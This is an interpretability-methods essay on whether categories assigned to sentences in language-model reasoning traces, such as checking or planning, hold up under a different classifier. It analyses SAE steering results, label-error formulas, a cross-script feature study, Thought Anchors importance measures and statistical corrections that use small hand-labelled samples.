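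Goudarzi and colleagues clustered solutions by word frequency in another part of their study, but not here. Doing so here would show whether text clusters shift just as much. A more direct test would be to reword each solution without changing its approach, then use the model's activations on the new version to check whether it stays in the same cluster. The reworded text would probably be less predictable to the model, which affects the gradient measurement. The comparison should therefore use only reworded solutions, some with the same approach and some with different ones.

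### Steering with the selected category

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether their SAE categories could be used to improve a model's reasoning. They built a hybrid in which a base model writes the solution and a reasoning model follows along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE picks the strongest category in the reasoning model's activations. The hybrid then adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, at a strength chosen by a small neural network. They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed:

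gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

They then replaced parts of the hybrid with random choices for two pairs of models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The results are averages over two sets of maths problems.

| Change to the hybrid | Gap recovered in the two pairs |
|---|---|
| None | About 77% in both |
| Vector from a random category | 20% to 28% |
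| Random directions instead of the learned vectors | −28% and −13% |
| Random directions and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The drop from 77% to between 20% and 28% shows that it matters which category's vector the hybrid uses. This supports treating the categories as causal, at least in these models. The support is much weaker for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning traces. Their categories scored about as well with the LLM judges, but their hybrids recovered only about 11% of the gap on average, compared with 76% for models trained by reinforcement learning.

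The category names did not affect these results. Each vector was trained to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at the positions in its category, so swapping the names "checking" and "computing" would not change any figure in the table.

A category based on wording could also work well for steering. Suppose one category mostly contains positions where the next word is "Wait". Training would give it a vector that makes the base model write "Wait", and the model might then check its work without further steering. Ma and colleagues warn more generally that steering that produces a cue word can lead to more reflective text even if the feature represents only the word.

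In one published example, the hybrid checks its work, although none of the six categories that steered it is named for checking. It first calculates an answer of 1, writes that this looks too low, tries other values and reaches the correct answer, 17. The base model alone gets the problem wrong. The six categories include "Performing Calculations", "Problem Decomposition" and "Generating Candidate Answers". Either the base model did the checking by itself, or a vector named for something else prompted it.

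Using a random category doesn't test the names because each vector was trained for its own positions and would probably do badly elsewhere, whatever its training positions had in common. A better control would sort the same positions into the same number of groups by the reasoning model's next word, then train a vector for each group. If these vectors also recovered 77% of the gap, the steering result would not be evidence that the categories capture more than vocabulary.

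### Editing sentences for both classifiers

A reclassification test can use the same edits on both classifiers. The procedure would be:

1. On separate traces, list the words most typical of the sentences that each classifier puts in a category.
2. Delete these cue words from the category's sentences. In another copy, delete the same number of other words.
3. Insert the cue words into sentences from other categories. In another copy, insert unrelated words.
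4. Paraphrase the category's sentences without using any cue words.
5. Ask people who haven't seen the labels what each edited sentence does.
6. Have both classifiers label every version.

If a classifier uses activations, the model has to process each edited sentence again, with the earlier text unchanged. An LLM judge should also use descriptions that don't quote typical phrases.

Suppose, in an invented example, that both classifiers originally gave the same labels to 200 checking sentences and 200 computing sentences:

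| Sentences | Checking, according to people | Source method | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 checking sentences, unedited | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, without cue words | 190 | 80 | 75 |
| The same, without other words | 190 | 185 | 180 |
| The same, paraphrased | 185 | 70 | 80 |
| 200 computing sentences with cue words added | 20 | 130 | 140 |

Both classifiers rely heavily on the cue words. Deleting them removes 105 more checking labels from each classifier's output than deleting other words does, although people still see a check in almost every sentence.

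Agreement between the classifiers would not reveal this. If 70 of the sentences without cue words kept their checking label under both classifiers, the two would still agree on 185 of the 200, with a kappa of 0.84. Researchers therefore need to compare each classifier's labels with the human labels as well as with the other classifier's.

If only the second classifier lost its checking labels, the problem would be with that classifier, and its original agreement with the source method would only weakly support the category. If neither lost them, the agreement would not depend on the words in the list. The paraphrases would then show whether it depended on other aspects of the wording, such as sentence structure.

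An inserted word can also change what a model does. Adding "Wait" to a calculation step such as "17 × 20 is 340" may lead the model to go back over its earlier work. Researchers can test this by letting the model continue from both versions of the sentence. If it returns to earlier results more often after the version with "Wait", the word has helped to start a check, and a classifier that changes its label to checking may be right.

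## Whether findings hold when the labels change

When two classifiers disagree about 200 of 1,000 sentences, the effect on a study depends on what its researchers concluded from the labels. Switching classifiers may barely change a claim about how common checking is, but it could reverse one about what checking does.

### What each kind of finding depends on

| Finding | Example | Label errors that threaten it |
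|---|---|---|
| How common a behaviour is | A quarter of the sentences check earlier work | More errors in one direction than in the other |
| Which model shows more of it | Model A checks more often than model B | Error rates that differ between the models |
| Which category matters most | Checking shifts the answer more than computing does | Errors that are more common among influential sentences, or among uninfluential ones |

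In the 1,000-sentence example, 80 sentences leave the checking category and 70 enter it, so its share falls by only one percentage point.

For a comparison between models, let r be the classifier's recall for checking and f the share of other sentences that it wrongly labels as checking. If a model's true share of checking is p, the observed share is rp + f(1 − p). When r and f are the same for both models,

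observed difference = true difference × (r − f)

With the source labels as truth, r is 0.68 and f is 0.09 in the example. If both models have these rates, the measured difference between them is 59% of its true size and keeps its direction. Unequal error rates can reverse it. Suppose model A really checks in 25% of its sentences. The classifier labels 24% as checking. If model B checks in only 20% but says "wait" so often that f rises to 0.19, the classifier labels 29% as checking. Young's model rankings changed with the classifier, which shows that the order of real models can depend on the labels too.

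### How label error shrinks a gap

Claims about importance compare an average outcome, such as how far a sentence shifts the final answer, between one category and the rest. Call the true average μ₁ for checking sentences and μ₀ for all others. Two properties of the labels then matter:

- Positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision: the share of sentences labelled as checking that really are checks.
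- Negative predictive value (NPV): the share of sentences with other labels that really aren't checks.

Each labelled group is a mixture of real checks and other sentences, so the observed averages are

labelled as checking: PPV × μ₁ + (1 − PPV) × μ₀

labelled as something else: (1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

If we again treat the source labels as correct, the second classifier's PPV for checking is 170/240, or 0.71, and its NPV is 680/760, or 0.89. Together, these error rates multiply a true gap by 0.60, so a gap of 0.10 appears as 0.06. Researchers would need nearly three times as many sentences to detect the smaller gap.

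Classifier errors shrink the measured gap more when a category is rare. If only 5% of sentences were checks and the classifier kept the same r and f, its PPV would fall to 0.28 and the factor to 0.26. The same gap of 0.10 would then appear as less than 0.03.

### When errors are related to the outcome

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the outcome. On average, the checks that the classifier misses must be as important as those it finds, and its false alarms must be as important as the other sentences that aren't checks. The table uses invented importance scores to show what can happen when this assumption fails. Each case has the same 80 missed checks and 70 false alarms.

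| Errors | True averages (checking, other) | Observed averages (checking, other) | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to importance | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.06 |
| False alarms unusually important (0.40 on average) | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Missed checks unusually important (0.60 on average) | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.17, 0.24 | −0.07 |

In the second row, label error creates a false gap, and in the third it reverses a real one. Both could easily happen with reasoning traces. For example, a classifier that labels a step as a check only if it ends in "Correct" would miss the checks that uncover a mistake, which probably change the answer most.

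With three or more categories, even unrelated errors can change a ranking. Suppose the true averages are 0.22 for computing, 0.20 for checking and 0.50 for planning. The second classifier's checking group is 12.5% planning sentences, while its computing group is less than 5% planning. The observed averages are therefore 0.24 for checking and 0.23 for computing, which reverses their true order. The formula compares one category with everything else, so it doesn't rule this out.

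### A finding that held under two sets of labels

One result in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) stayed almost the same when the labels changed. The paper studies SAE features, which come from the internals of Gemma-3-27B. A language model labels each feature with a short description, such as "Olympic athletes", after reading the texts that activate it most. Claude Sonnet wrote one set of labels and Gemini Flash Lite another.

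The study tests whether a feature responds to the same content in different scripts. Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts either into the other without changing a sentence's words or meaning. For each of 300 sentences, Karne found the features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. He kept those whose labels described content rather than a script, a language or particular words, and counted how often they failed to activate on the Serbian versions.

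The features missed Cyrillic sentences more often than Latin ones, and this asymmetry grew with depth in the network:

| Layer | Cyrillic misses ÷ Latin misses, Claude's labels | Cyrillic misses ÷ Latin misses, Gemini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 31 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 40 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| 53 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

At layer 16, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. At layer 53, the features selected with Claude's labels missed 34.6% of the Cyrillic cases and 25.6% of the Latin ones.

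The content filter discarded 1,744 of Claude's 5,238 labels and 1,401 of Gemini's 5,211. According to the paper, one Claude model filtered both sets, so the counts probably differ because Claude and Gemini described the features differently. Karne instead presents the gap as a difference in strictness between two judges.

The asymmetry held largely because it hardly depends on the labels. The labels only determine which features are compared, and the misses come directly from the activations. Karne found similar ratios after removing the filter. The miss rates were less stable. At layer 16, removing the filter lowered the rate for Latin script from 20.8% to 14.4%.

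Karne also concludes that the labels overstate what the features detect, and this conclusion depends much more on the labels. He inspected 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, something else must have activated the feature in English and Russian. Those cases show that the label describes the feature poorly, but not that the feature fails to detect the named concept in Serbian.

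### Three measures of importance, one set of labels

In *Thought Anchors*, the categories define the groups whose importance is compared, so a change of labels could matter much more. For their 20 traces, Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They compared the categories on three measures:

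| Measure | Procedure for each sentence | Highest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Make the model answer immediately, 100 times before the sentence and 100 times after it | Computation |
| Counterfactual | Let the model finish its reasoning with the sentence, and with a replacement that differs in meaning | Planning, uncertainty management |
| Attention | Measure how strongly later sentences attend to it, using the 16 attention heads that focus most narrowly | Planning, uncertainty management, self checking |

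The first two measures compare distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ]

In the counterfactual measure, p(a) is the probability of answer a when the sentence is replaced, and q(a) is its probability with the original sentence. The measure is 0 if replacing the sentence doesn't change the answer probabilities.

The measures can disagree about computation because a calculation may change the answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately, even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost inevitable. Bogdan and colleagues therefore prefer the counterfactual measure. When they repeated the analysis with a second model on the same ten problems, planning and uncertainty management again ranked above computation.

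These comparisons all used the same eight categories, and the three measures shared one set of GPT-4o labels. If errors in those labels favour planning, switching from one measure to another won't reveal them. The measures do agree weakly without the categories, since sentences that received more attention also tended to have more influence on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22.

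In one published trace, a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. The most important sentence by the counterfactual measure begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value". GPT-4o labelled it as planning, but its instructions put alternative plans under uncertainty management, so a second classifier might label it differently. That change would affect the comparison between those two categories, but not the claim that both matter more than computation.

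Other label changes would affect that claim. After "Wait, let me check my calculations again", the model repeats the conversion in nine sentences. GPT-4o labelled all nine as computation, out of 24 computation sentences in the published part of the trace. A second classifier could reasonably label them as self checking. If repeated calculations seldom change the answer, moving these sentences to self checking would raise the average for computation and narrow its gap with planning.

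Because GPT-4o could see the whole trace, it could have called a tentative suggestion "planning" when the model later followed it, and a similar one "uncertainty" when the model didn't. The labels would then partly depend on what each sentence led to, which is close to what the importance scores measure. A second classifier should therefore read each trace only up to the end of the sentence it is labelling.

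This test would take little work, because the importance scores don't depend on the categories and the sampling is already done. Researchers would only need to relabel the sentences, recalculate the averages and check whether planning and uncertainty management still rank above computation. However, the confidence interval would be rough with only ten problems.

### How often annotation choices change conclusions

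Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models to label text. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks with human-defined categories, such as the political position of a manifesto sentence. For each task, 18 language models labelled the texts using several prompts. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

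A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels produced a significant difference where the human labels produced none, missed a difference that the human labels produced, or reversed its direction. The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models, 50% for the smallest and 53% for random labels. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of the cases without a real one. They missed 32% of the real differences and reversed 4%.

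These figures don't transfer directly to reasoning traces. The tasks are different, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The criterion is also strict, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred with strong effects.

Accurate labels sometimes led to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the results were worse than with random errors at the same F1, which suggests that the models' mistakes were related to the groups being compared.

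Choosing among classifiers after seeing the results makes false findings much more likely. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, Baumann and colleagues could find at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false one. When they used only the seven best models, they could still do this for 70%. A study that tries several second classifiers should therefore report the results from all of them.

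### Correcting errors with a small hand-labelled sample

A small number of reliable hand labels can correct a finding based on thousands of automatic ones. The simplest correction estimates PPV and NPV from the hand-labelled sample and divides the observed gap by PPV + NPV − 1. In the example, dividing 0.06 by 0.60 recovers the true gap of 0.10, but the correction works only if errors in the automatic labels are unrelated to importance.

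Design-based supervised learning avoids that assumption. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each automatic label with a corrected value:

Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π) × (Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the predicted label, Y is the hand label, and R is 1 if a person labelled the sentence and 0 otherwise. π is the probability that the sentence was chosen for hand labelling. Only hand-labelled sentences receive a correction, and dividing by π scales up those corrections to account for the sentences that nobody checked.

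Suppose a classifier labels 24% of 10,000 sentences as checking, and a person labels a random sample of 100 of the 10,000, so π is 0.01. The person finds seven checks that the classifier missed and four false alarms. With the classifier's label as ĝ, the average correction is (7 − 4)/100, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected share is 27%. Its standard error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 for an estimate from the 100 hand labels alone.

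The method works even if the classifier is badly biased, because the random sample measures the bias. It requires accurate hand labels and a known, nonzero probability π of selecting each sentence for hand labelling. Egami and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference, another method from 2023, as a similar framework.

Without the correction, 95% confidence intervals in their simulation contained the true value only about 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate. They also estimated how common various categories were in real datasets, using 100 hand labels for each. For misinformation, the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points, and the correction removed almost all of the bias. The corrected estimate's typical error, which also includes random variation, was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone. For toxicity, where the automatic labels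 were only 57% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0, so the automatic labels added almost nothing.

Egami and colleagues designed the method for analyses in which the category is the outcome, such as estimates of how common a behaviour is or which model shows more of it. In *Thought Anchors*, the category is the predictor and importance is the outcome. Researchers can still use the method for simple averages. The average importance of checking sentences is their total importance divided by their number, and researchers can estimate both with the corrected labels.

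Corrections also make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase reflects real uncertainty, because uncorrected labels make a finding look more precise than it is.

### When there is no agreed true label

All these corrections treat the hand labels as correct. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that accurate hand labels may not be feasible in some settings, and Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which their annotators disagreed. For behaviour categories, removing such texts would often remove the sentences in dispute.

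Suppose a second person labels the same 100 sentences and counts every repeated calculation as a check. This person finds 15 missed checks and two false alarms, so the corrected share is 37% instead of 27%. Both corrections are statistically valid, but each applies one person's definition to the whole collection. More hand labels would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't settle which definition to use.

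The shrinkage formula has the same problem, because using it requires deciding which labels are true. If the source labels are right and the second classifier's errors are unrelated to importance, the second classifier's gap should be about 0.60 times the source method's. If the second classifier is right, the calculation reverses, and its gap should be about 1.7 times the source method's. If the two gaps are real and roughly equal, neither assumption explains them.

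Researchers can still find out which disputed sentences a finding depends on. In the example, they would compare the average importance of four groups: the 170 sentences that both methods label as checking, the 80 that only the source method does, the 70 that only the second classifier does, and the remaining 680. If the 80 matter as much as the 170, and the 70 matter as little as the 680, the source method's boundary predicts importance better. If the 80 and the 70 both fall halfway between the other two groups, neither boundary predicts better, and the researchers should report the gap in importance under both sets of labels.
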